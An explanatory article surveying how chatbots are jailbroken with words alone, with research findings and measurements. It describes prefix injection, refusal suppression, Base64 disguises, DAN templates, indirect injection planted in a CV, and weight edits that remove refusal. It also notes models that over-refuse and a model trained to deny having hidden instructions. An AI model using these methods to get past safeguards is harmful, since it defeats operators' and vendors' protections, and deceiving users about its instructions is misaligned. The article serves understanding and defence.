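# Jailbreaking chatbots with words alone: hidden system prompts, harmful answers and strange outputs

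## What a chatbot reads, and what counts as a jailbreak

Jailbreaking a chatbot means using the wording of a message to get it to do something that its maker or operator meant to prevent. It takes no programming or access to the chatbot's code, only ordinary sentences typed into the usual text box. A successful attempt may produce an answer that the maker considers harmful, such as advice on committing a crime, or reveal the hidden instructions that a company placed before the conversation. Chatbots also sometimes produce strange or hostile text that nobody asked for, even when the sender meant the message innocently.

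The word "jailbreak" is older than chatbots. Unix computers had "jails" that confined a program to one part of the file system, and the term may have started with the tools people used to break out of them. It spread after 2007 with the iPhone, whose owners jailbroke it to run software that Apple had not approved. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, users immediately applied the word to it. By the end of that day they had found several ways around the safeguards, according to the post *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*. *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* reviewed the known methods almost a week after the release and reported that one which had worked on 4 December already seemed partly blocked. The press soon used the word too, in headlines such as Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*.

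The comparison with phones is loose, because jailbreaking a phone changes its software, while jailbreaking a chatbot with words leaves the model unchanged. The chatbot jailbreak works entirely through the text the model receives, which includes much more than what the user typed.

### From the text box to the reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Suppose a shop called Acme uses a chatbot as an assistant on its website. This example combines two from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave. Acme's developer has written a system prompt, a set of instructions that a vendor or developer places before the conversation and that the user usually does not see. It tells the assistant to discuss only Acme's products, leave refunds to staff in the store, and keep the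 instructions private. A customer now asks for a kettle that would suit a small kitchen.

The shop's software always sends the model the system prompt first, then everything the customer and the assistant have written so far, then the new question. If the assistant has looked up a product page, the software includes the text of that page too. All this text is the context, and the model answers using only the context and what it learned in training.

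OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025) describes how messages are joined into one sequence for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download. Each message begins with a special marker, followed by the name of a role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. A second marker separates this heading from the text, and a third ends the message. The software joins the messages and converts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each marker is also a token. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then predicts the most likely next token, or one of the likely ones, adds it to the sequence, and repeats this until it produces a marker that means stop. When the customer asks another question, the software sends the whole exchange again with the new message at the end. If a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long for the model to process,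 OpenAI's software shortens it, favoring the newest and most relevant parts.

In the Harmony format, the "system" message holds OpenAI's own settings, such as the date and the list of built-in tools, and the "developer" message holds a shop's instructions. Most people call either one the system prompt, which causes some confusion.

A company can also filter a chatbot's input or output with a classifier, a separate model that blocks text it classifies as harmful. TDWI's *What Is Jailbreaking* (2026) describes both uses. An input filter stops known jailbreaks before they reach the model, but people then look for wording that gets past it. An output filter blocks harmful text before the user sees it and handles new wording better, but it adds some delay and some false alarms. Customers can't easily tell these layers apart, because a polite "I can't help with that" might come from the model's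 training, Acme's instructions or a filter.

### Labels without a lock

The role labels exist so that the model can treat Acme's instructions differently from a customer's. Early chatbots did this badly. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every instruction in "kernel mode", with full control of the machine, because the models could give a sentence from a stranger's web page as much weight as one from the developer. The paper proposed that the system prompt should outrank the user, and the user should outrank anything a tool returns.

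Similar orders are now common. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) sorts the message types used by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into three levels: system, user and tool. The October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* has more levels. "Root" rules come first; they come only from OpenAI, and no message can override them. System, developer and user instructions follow, in that order. Last are guidelines that a user can override by implication, as when a request to talk like a pirate permits some swearing. Tool output and quoted text have no authority unless someone higher in the order grants it.

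Software does enforce one part of this. The application sets the role of each message, so anything a customer types into Acme's text box is labelled "user", even if it is written to look like a message from Acme's management. But a language model has no equivalent of the check an operating system makes before it lets a program open a file. The label is just another part of the sequence the model reads, and the model has learned from examples to give some parts more weight than others.

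*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why security engineers find this so awkward. SQL is the language websites use to query their databases. For years attackers typed SQL commands into web forms and the database ran them. Engineers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database could never mistake the text for a command. No equivalent fix exists for a language model, which receives everything through one channel and only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, or mark which part is data, but the underlying technology does not distinguish between the two. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever solve the problem completely.

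Training can make models follow higher-ranking messages more reliably. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training on simple conflicts. The model receives an order in a high-ranking message, such as to answer only yes or no, and an attempt to make it break that order in a lower-ranking one. A short script checks the reply, and the model earns a reward if it followed the original order. After this training, a version of GPT-5 Mini scored 0.95 on a test of conflicts between developers and users, up from 0.83. That is a good result for a language model, though a file system that enforced its permissions only 95% of the time would be considered broken. On conflicts between system messages and developers, the score stayed at 0.86. The training may have had a drawback, since the model's score on a measure of preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40, though OpenAI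 lists that result under the heading of no regressions.

Part of the trouble may lie in how models represent the labels. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical passages under different labels, so that only the label could make a difference, and then applied them to a short conversation about gardening. Passages from one of the roles registered as that role at 85% with the correct labels and at 83% with no labels. When the researchers labelled the entire conversation as user input, the same passages still registered at 85% as their original role and at 2% as the user's, so the role the model assigned depended more on style than on the label. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026)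 describes a related failure, in which a model gives the user's request more internal weight than the system instruction that should outrank it.

### Where refusals come from

A vendor's most important rules don't have to appear in the context, because the vendor trains the model to follow them. In safety training, the vendor uses many requests that the model should refuse, each paired with a suitable reply, and adjusts the model until such replies become likely. A further stage rewards good replies and penalises bad ones. Wallace and colleagues trained a model to follow their hierarchy in much the same way. In one of their examples, the system prompt sets up an adviser on hobbies, a user message tries to make it push expensive equipment from a particular shop, and the target answer is a one-line apology.

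So a refusal is a prediction like any other reply. Training has made it probable after requests that resemble the ones in the training data. A model may therefore refuse a harmless request that looks like a harmful one, which is known as over-refusal; Wallace and colleagues saw more of it in their own model after the training. A model may also answer a forbidden request that doesn't look like one, and jailbreakers search for such requests.

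### Jailbreak, extraction and injection

In the broad sense, a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training, or its operator's rules, should have stopped. Prompt extraction is getting a model to reveal its system prompt or other hidden context. Prompt injection is input that a model treats as instructions although it comes from someone not entitled to give them. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, treat the order of precedence as a key defence against all three, and a single incident can easily be two of them at once. Acme's assistant shows how:

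| What happens | Jailbreak? | Extraction? | Injection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer asks for the football scores; the assistant declines | No | No | No |
| The customer works the football question into a story about kettles; the assistant answers it | Yes, against the shop's rule | No | Hardly: the customer gave no false orders |
| The customer announces that the shop's rule has changed; the assistant goes along and talks football | Yes | No | Yes, direct |
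| The customer gets the assistant to recite the shop's private instructions | Yes, since the shop forbade it | Yes | Depends on the wording |
| A product review contains a line addressed to the assistant, which then recommends a rival's kettle | Not in the usual sense | No | Yes, indirect |

Some people would fill in the table differently. The term "prompt injection" took hold in September 2022, a few months after it first appeared on Twitter, through Willison (2022), *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Simon Willison, a programmer, was writing about a harmless demonstration by Riley Goodside, who had asked a model to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an order to ignore the task and print a joke, and the model printed the joke. Willison chose the name because the attack resembled SQL injection. By 2024 he was complaining, in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking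 are not the same thing*, that people used it to mean something else. According to the distinction quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, injection requires a developer's trusted text and a stranger's untrusted text to be joined in one prompt, whereas jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model. By that definition, the customer who talks the assistant into discussing football is using prompt injection, not jailbreaking.

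Others define the terms differently. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) treats a jailbreak as a user overriding the system's safety instructions, and an injection as a tool's output overriding the user. Wallace and colleagues note that jailbreaks often conflict with no earlier instruction at all, because the model learned the rule they break in training. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* describes how a public argument among several of these people changed its writer's mind about the definitions. The broad sense of "jailbreak" is the practical one for commercial chatbots, since users seldom know which kind of rule they have broken. But with so broad a definition, the "jailbreaks" reported in two studies can be quite different things.

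Extraction also raises the question of how a model should behave when someone asks about text it must not show. System prompts can hold business logic, safety rules and, unwisely, passwords, and knowing the prompt can help with other attacks. The *Model Spec* compares the prompt to a training manual, which a customer-service agent uses but does not hand over. Acme's assistant may therefore tell a customer that it can't approve refunds, but not that it has been told to sound sympathetic when saying so. If a user asks whether the instructions contain a certain word, OpenAI wants the model to refuse and counts both "yes" and "no" as violations, though it concedes that even a refusal reveals something in response to some cleverly built questions. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues took a less honest approach, training their model to answer as though it could not see the system prompt. If a user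 asked about the first message of the chat, the model would say that the user's question was the first message. A chatbot's denial that it has hidden instructions is therefore poor evidence either way.

Many jailbreaks circulate as prompt templates, reusable texts with a slot for any request. The best-known early one, which Vice described, had ChatGPT play a character called DAN who was free of OpenAI's rules. A jailbreak that works across a wide range of forbidden requests is called universal, and vendors worry about those far more than about a trick that yields one bad answer. Templates also let researchers hold the request fixed and vary the words around it.

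### Attacks that need more than a text box

MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, covers changing a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and tampering with its safety mechanisms, as well as attacks that rely on wording. An attacker who alters the weights or safety mechanisms doesn't need clever phrasing, but does need a copy of the model or access to the system that runs it.

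Computed strings are closer to jailbreaking with words alone. Schneier on Security's *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* reports on research in which a program searched for sequences of characters that made a model comply when added to the end of a request. These strings go into the text box, but they often look like scrambled text, and nobody would find them by trying to persuade or confuse a chatbot in plain language. The program can also generate practically as many as an attacker wants.

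In indirect injection, the attacker puts plain-language instructions in material the chatbot will read, rather than typing them into the chat. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. The applicant deceives the recruiter, who is the chatbot's user, without ever using the chatbot.

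## Why wording can defeat safety training: theory and measurements inside models

A refusal is a prediction that training has made likely, so a jailbreak succeeds when it makes some other reply more likely. Vendors put a great deal of work into safety training, yet a jailbreak of a few sentences can defeat it. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes. Competing objectives are conflicts between the things a vendor trains a model to do. Mismatched generalization is a gap between what a model can do and what it has learned to refuse. Researchers were still using both terms in 2026.

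A harmless rule shows how both work. Suppose a vendor trains its chatbot never to give football scores, using thousands of examples in which someone asks for a score and the chatbot politely declines.

### Competing objectives

The vendor has also trained this chatbot to predict text and to follow instructions, and these goals usually don't conflict with the rule about football. But a user might ask for last night's score and tell the chatbot to start its reply with a cheerful sentence agreeing to help. The chatbot writes that sentence because it is harmless in itself and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions. The chatbot is then most likely to give the score, because in the text it learned from, people who say they'd love to answer a question nearly always go on to answer it.

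Wei and colleagues call this prefix injection. They also describe refusal suppression, in which the user sets style rules that forbid apologies and other phrases that refusals tend to start with. When the model follows these rules, it is unlikely to begin with those phrases, and the opening it writes instead tends to lead into an answer. The DAN template relied on much the same conflict, giving dense instructions for playing the character and asking for replies that opened with the character's name.

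### Mismatched generalization

A model learns to write from text far more varied than the examples in its safety training. That text includes Morse code, so a capable model can read the football question in Morse code and answer it. But the vendor's examples of refusals were all questions in plain English. Nothing in the safety training made the model likely to refuse the Morse code version, so it answers as it would any other question.

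Wei and colleagues demonstrated this with Base64, an encoding that turns data into a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 could follow instructions in Base64, and when the researchers asked for the reply in Base64 too, it answered 34% of a set of forbidden requests. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand the message. At least with this disguise, the more capable model was less safe. Translation, synonyms and unusual output formats can also produce requests that a model understands but its safety training doesn't cover.

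### How the two causes fared in tests

The researchers tried 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. They then tried the three best methods on another 317 requests they had not looked at while designing the attacks. They judged the replies by hand, counting any on-topic answer as a success, whether or not it was accurate.

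The controls show that the wording of the extra instructions mattered, not just their presence. With prefix injection, GPT-4 answered seven of the 32 requests when the required opening committed it to helping, and two when the opening was only a greeting. It answered eight requests with refusal suppression, and none when the rules were reversed to encourage apologies. On Claude v1.3, though, prefix injection got no answers with either opening, so a conflict that seems universal in theory didn't always produce a jailbreak.

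These controls can't show that the training goals are the reason. Wei and colleagues had no access to the training of any of the models, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. The two categories are also so broad that it is hard to think of a successful jailbreak that fits neither. Better support comes from a model that its vendor trained against one style of attack. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, and even a harmless request phrased the same way, yet at least one other method worked for each of the 32 forbidden requests. We would expect this if the model had learned to recognise particular patterns.

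Wei and colleagues also argued that making models bigger would not solve either problem. The published training method behind GPT-4's predecessors penalized the model for drifting too far from the original text predictor, so the training goal itself included a trade-off between safety and ordinary prediction. And a bigger model has more abilities for safety training to cover. They concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

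Recent work still uses this account but has not settled whether it is correct. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on mismatched generalization and tests whether techniques that a model resists individually succeed when combined. A survey of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026, *SoK*) attributes the success of persuasion and role-play to models' general tendency to be helpful and follow instructions, which is the competing-objectives explanation in different words.

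### The model as a mixture

Wei and colleagues explained why certain jailbreaks work. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Wolf, Avnery and colleagues tried to prove that some jailbreak always exists if safety training makes bad behaviour rare without removing it.

Before it has read anything, a language model assigns some probability to every possible text. Call this distribution P. The model learned from many sources, some civil and some vicious, so one can sort what it learned into a badly behaved part, P₋, and a well behaved part, P₊:

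P = αP₋ + (1−α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part. Safety training makes α very small, so the model rarely writes as P₋ would. But α is only the starting weight. Once the model has read a prompt s, the odds in favour of the bad part become

α/(1−α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

The second factor compares how likely each part would have been to produce the prompt. A reader makes the same inference on finding a page torn from an unknown book. Even if the library has very few crime novels, a paragraph or two about a body in the study is enough to show that the page came from one.

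Suppose the odds of P₋ start at one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is ten times more likely under P₋ than under P₊. Each sentence then multiplies the odds by ten. After three sentences they are one in a thousand, after six they are even, and after eight they are 100 to 1, so the model's next sentence will almost certainly come from P₋.

If the vendor trains harder and makes the bad part a thousand times rarer, the odds start at one in a billion, but the attacker needs only three more sentences. Each further thousandfold reduction adds only another three. In general, if the odds start at about α and each sentence multiplies them by e^β, they become even after about log(1/α)/β sentences. For the earlier odds of one in a million, log(1/α) is 13.8 and β is 2.3, which gives six sentences.

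The theorem itself asks for slightly more text, because it guarantees how badly the model will behave. It scores behaviour from −1 to +1 and finds that a prompt of

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)/β

sentences brings the average score down to within ε of the level set for the bad part. For ε = 0.01, the example needs about nine sentences.

Wolf and colleagues extend this to some common precautions. A system prompt that tells the model to behave well helps, but the attacker can overcome it by adding text roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for P₊, so the attacker needs more text in total than in a single message. If a vendor generated a thousand replies and showed only the best, the attacker in the example would need just three more sentences.

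They tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from Meta. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so they made a stand-in by training a copy on statements expressing disagreeableness. They then fed sentences from the copy to the original. The original's predictions moved towards the copy's, and its behaviour switched after about three sentences, close to the theory's estimate. A default system prompt with instructions to behave well delayed the switch by about one sentence.

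So little text was enough because each sentence multiplied the odds of the bad part by an estimated 150 or more. Across the behaviours and models tested, plausible starting weights for that part ranged from about one in 66 million down to one in ten trillion. In the same experiment on a model without safety training, β was about five times smaller. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinctive, and so easier to call up.

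### What the proof assumes, and why a filter escapes it

Any model can be written as a mixture, so the equation assumes almost nothing. The proof depends on P₋ meeting two conditions. Its text must stay distinguishable from P₊'s however long the prompt grows, or the odds stop changing. It must also keep behaving badly after any prompt, which is a strong requirement. A model that had learned to break off in the middle of a harmful passage and apologise would give very little weight to any part that never apologises. If training could remove a behaviour completely, α would be zero and the theorem would not apply.

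The theorem also doesn't directly give an attacker a useful jailbreak. The proof builds its prompt by sampling from P₋, which a real attacker can't do, although the experiment shows that a substitute for P₋ may be good enough. The theorem also covers only the next sentence the model writes. The experiments tested traits and opinions, and getting a chatbot to write a disagreeable sentence is much easier than getting a competent answer to a dangerous question. However, the prompt lengths are upper limits, so a clever prompt might be shorter.

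The theorem covers what the model writes, so it doesn't apply to a filter outside the model, which isn't part of P. Eight sentences of build-up may make the model likely to write a harmful reply, but they don't make a separate classifier that reads only the reply less likely to flag it. The closest case in the paper is a vendor who picks the best of several replies. If all the replies are bad, the vendor still has to send one, whereas a filter can withhold them all.

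So the proof sets no limit on what a model and a filter can achieve together, but filters aren't necessarily reliable. As Wei and colleagues pointed out, a filter that can't decode Base64 will let it through, and clever wording may also fool a filter that reads the attacker's text as well as the reply.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

Both accounts date from 2023 and treat the model more or less as a black box. In 2024, researchers began to publish measurements of where safety training takes effect. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, two small open models with about seven billion weights each. Each model comes in a base version without safety training and a chat version with it, so the two versions can be compared.

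The researchers sent 330 harmful requests to the chat versions of Llama and Gemma. Llama began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock refusal phrases, and Gemma began 96.7% with a single phrase. The researchers then tested the base versions, which had no safety training, by writing a short refusal at the start of each reply and letting the model continue. Depending on the phrase, this cut the share of requests that got harmful replies from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. The base models had learned from ordinary text that a paragraph that starts with a refusal usually continues that way.

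Safety training can therefore look successful after changing only the opening of a reply. To test for this, Qi and colleagues gave the base and chat versions the same harmful answers and compared their predictions token by token. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

Such training can pass a test and still fail later. The probability of a complete harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that token. If training pushes the first probability to zero, the product is zero, even if the second is still close to one. In that case, anyone who gets the first token into the answer will probably get the rest too.

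Qi and colleagues suggest that models learn the shortcut because people who write training examples don't write answers that start out harmful and turn into a refusal halfway. A model that always opens with a refusal also never produces a half-finished harmful answer for the reward stage to penalise.

In one test, researchers wrote the first tokens of a harmful answer for the Llama chat model, which a developer with direct access can do. The model went on to produce harmful text in 42.1% of cases when given five such tokens, and in 57.0% when given 40. A user typing into a text box can't write the model's reply, but can use prefix injection, which asks the model to begin its reply with particular words, to a similar effect.

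The researchers then trained Llama further on 256 examples in which a reply begins harmfully, breaks off and refuses, mixed with ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% after five tokens and from 57.0% to 4.5% after 40. The computed strings described earlier still worked 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. The model's score on a general test of helpfulness fell by about two points.

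Deepening the training reduced the weakness, which is good evidence that shallow training causes some of it. But every attack in the study needed special access or a computer search. Qi and colleagues did not test persuasion, role-play or disguised requests, so applying their results to jailbreaking with words alone is an inference. That inference is reasonable for prefix injection, but for a question in Morse code, a model might need training on Morse code as much as deeper training.

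Later work has largely confirmed the finding and added explanations. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) explains that early tokens receive the strongest training signal, whichever method the vendor uses, because they influence everything after them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, training on sample answers or on preferences between answers mainly changes predictions of the early tokens and leaves later predictions close to the base model's.

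But safety training can be made deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduced the training in stages and measured how strongly three models suppressed harmful text at each token position. Average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens was 9.0 with staged training, compared with 3.3 with a standard method. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the conversation before it commits to an answer, which moves the effect of the training away from the first words.

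*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds a more surprising qualification. Its method inserts the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and examines the model's internal activity at that point. This activity distinguishes harmful replies from harmless ones, and the difference becomes clearer as the reply gets longer. The signal is much weaker at the reply's ordinary words. So a model may continue a harmful answer even when its internal activity deep into the reply marks the content as harmful, because its training never connected that signal to stopping.

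### A direction for refusal

Each layer of a model represents a token as a list of thousands of numbers. One can think of the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and of a concept as a direction in that space. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that corresponds to refusing in 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights.

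For each model, the researchers ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the model's internal activity just before it replied. They averaged the activity for each set and subtracted one average from the other. They did this at every layer and at several token positions, which gave many candidate directions, and kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of examples.

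Erasing that direction throughout the model made models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests mostly stop refusing. Models refused even harmless requests when the direction was added. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. Editing the weights could make the erasure permanent, which cost less than five dollars of computing for a model with 70 billion weights. The erasure barely affected scores on most general tests.

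Nobody can do this from a text box, but a smaller experiment in the same paper, on the 1.8-billion-weight Qwen model, links the refusal direction to wording. When Arditi and colleagues added a computed string to 128 harmful requests, activity along the refusal direction dropped to about the level of a harmless request. A random string of the same length left it high. The computed string also affected the attention heads that contributed most to refusal. Attention heads control which earlier tokens the model draws on, and these shifted from the harmful request to the string itself. This is an appealing explanation of how added text can prevent a refusal, but it rests on one string in one very small model.

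In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) extracted a direction from one class of jailbreak and used it to weaken jailbreaks of other classes. This suggests that different jailbreaks may work in similar ways inside the model.

Researchers have since found the refusal direction in newer models, but they have also found that a single direction is too simple to describe refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted the direction from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and used it to study multiple-choice questions. It found that making a model answer with a letter suppresses refusal. This fits the idea of competing objectives quite well, since an answer limited to one letter leaves no room for a refusal.

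Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from declining hate speech to declining questions that lack necessary information. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs had a similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. But in all three models tested, pushing along any of these directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced. Erasing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined some 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. A single direction can therefore control how often a model refuses, but it isn't the whole mechanism behind refusal.

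Arditi and colleagues warned that their direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Later research suggests that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that a harmfulness signal appears at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal signal just after it. Some jailbreaks suppress refusal but leave the harmfulness signal in place. *Minionese* also cites Wollschläger and colleagues, who found, also in 2025, that whole families of directions can control refusal.

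### Detecting jailbreaks from internal activity

A vendor might catch jailbreaks by monitoring a model's internal activity, if that activity can register harm even when the model answers. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) examined eight open models with about 3 to 8 billion weights, including base models, chat models and one deliberately modified to remove its refusals. For every layer, they compressed the activity into 20 numbers per prompt and trained a simple classifier to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. The classifiers did this well in all eight models, often from the early layers.

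The researchers then tried to stop the attacks. In the Llama 3.1 8B model without refusals, they skipped any layer where the classifier estimated a jailbreak probability above 70%. This blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the replies to 94 of 100 ordinary prompts intact. Most of the 22 failures were role-play prompts that repeated their instructions throughout the text.

Kadali and Papalexakis counted a jailbreak as blocked even if the model produced broken or repetitive text, so in some of the 78 successes the model may just have stopped making sense. The training and test jailbreaks also came from the same public collection, and most used the familiar methods of assigning a persona or cancelling the rules. The classifier worked even on base models, which have no safety training. It may therefore have learned to recognise what jailbreak prompts look like, and could miss one written in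 an unfamiliar style.

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) proposes a detector that needs no training on examples, so it has less opportunity to memorise old jailbreaks. It tracks how the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured in the middle layers, changes over the prompt.

### From small open models to commercial ones

Outside researchers measure small open models because the weights of GPT and Claude aren't public, and large models are expensive to study even when their weights are. Qi and colleagues chose Llama 2 and Gemma because they thought these models' safety training was the closest available to that of the leading commercial models. Arditi and colleagues said their findings might not hold for larger or proprietary models.

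That caution is justified because even closely related models can differ. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, from the same company, responded differently to Base64 because only one of them could decode it. Two models from the same open family can also behave quite differently inside. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) attacked two Llama models with computed strings and had each answer either from its final layer or from layer 15 of 32. On one set of harmful requests, the attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded 28% of the time at full depth and 4% at layer 15. For Llama 2 7B the rates were 44% and 36%, so a defence based on the Llama 3 results would have done little for it.

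Experiments on open models can show that a mechanism exists and that ordinary training methods can produce it, but not what the numbers would be for a particular commercial chatbot, which is larger, has had more safety training and may sit behind a filter.

Vendors can look inside their own models, and some have published what they found. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was then selling, in several situations, including a jailbreak. A follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined an unsuccessful jailbreak, though Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes like preliminary results from a lab meeting.

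Detection has come closest to practical use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested probes that read a model's internal activity to detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probes resisted jailbreaks about as well as separate classifiers trained for the same task, with both set to block only 0.1% of ordinary conversations. They also need little computation. A probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion to pass the same token through a separate model with 4 billion weights. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) takes the same approach with Google's commercial model and notes that probes often detect trouble earlier than classifiers that read the text. However, the comparison in *Constitutional Classifiers++* used a fixed collection of jailbreaks, whereas a real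 attacker can keep changing the wording until a jailbreak works.

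## Controlled experiments on how a request is worded

Measurements inside a model can suggest why wording matters, but not how often a particular wording works. To measure that, researchers keep a request the same, change the words around it, and count how often the model complies. They usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a judge says produced the forbidden result. This rate depends on the choice of judge and on what counts as an attempt.

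### What counts as a success

Suppose someone tries a jailbreak 100 times on the chatbot whose vendor trained it never to give football scores. It refuses 40 times, agrees to help but gives no score 25 times, gives a wrong score 20 times, and gives the right score 15 times. A judge that only looks for refusals will report a success rate of 60%. A judge that accepts any on-topic answer, as Wei and colleagues did, will report 35%. For someone who wanted the correct score, the success rate is 15%.

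Early studies often judged jailbreaks by searching replies for stock refusal phrases, the most lenient kind of judge. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tested a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. The replies they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They then paid five people to rate 1,361 replies, converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, and compared them with the verdicts of automated judges. Searching for refusal phrases overrated the jailbreaks by 0.48 on average, while four judges that relied on a language model overrated them by between 0.15 and 0.35.

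Souly and colleagues built a stricter judge, which asks a language model three questions about each reply and combines the answers:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2

"Refused" is either 0 or 1, and the other two ratings range from 0 to 1. A refusal therefore scores 0, as does a willing reply with no content. On average, this judge came within about 0.01 of the human ratings.

That might have settled the matter, but Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, gave several judges a harder test. They ran 11 jailbreak methods on GPT-4o mini, threw out the replies that contained a refusal, and labelled 330 of the others by hand. They counted a success only if the model had understood the request and answered it completely. Then they gave the same replies to judges from published work, including those of JailbreakRadar and HarmBench, two sets of standard jailbreak tests,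 and one built on Llama Guard, a safety classifier. Scaled to 100 replies, their figures work out as follows:

| Judge | Successes per 100 replies | Share of these that people also counted |
|---|---|---|
| Human labellers | 22 | |
| JailbreakRadar | 92 | 24% |
| HarmBench | 34 | 53% |
| StrongREJECT | 8 | 69% |
| Llama Guard | 0 | |

A researcher could report a success rate of 92% or 8% for the same replies, depending on which published judge they used. JailbreakRadar's judge tends to count any reply that sounds willing as a success. The StrongREJECT judge found only about a quarter of the successes that people found, although it had matched people closely in its makers' own test. Turning its graded score into a yes or no may explain part of this, but it also seems that a judge can do well on one batch of replies and badly on another.

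JailMeter's own judge first picks out the parts of a reply that are relevant to the request and ignores the rest. It agreed with the human labels on 97% of the replies, but Huang and colleagues wrote both the judge and the labeling rule, which put the other judges at a disadvantage.

How researchers define an attempt can change the success rate just as much. Suppose a wording works one time in ten. If researchers try it once on each request, the expected rate is 10%. If they try it up to 20 times per request and count the request as broken when any try works, the expected rate is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, provided the tries are independent. The 10% rate is more useful for judging whether the wording has much effect, and the 88% rate for predicting what a patient attacker can get.

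### Whether the answer is any use

It is hard to mark an answer to a dangerous question, because few people know whether the instructions would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse school mathematics or multiple-choice biology, jailbroke them, and marked the results. The tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that disappears:

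tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak)/normal accuracy

The accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect it.

The Llama model with 70 billion weights normally got 93.9% of the school mathematics problems right. PAIR, one of the eight attacks, uses a second language model to keep rewriting the message until the first model complies. It reduced accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. A simple override placed in the system prompt did not reduce accuracy, so the model could still solve the problems, and something about PAIR's rewritten messages interfered. The researchers found no clear relation between how often an attack worked and how much it reduced accuracy. The largest Llama model, with 405 billion weights, did no better.

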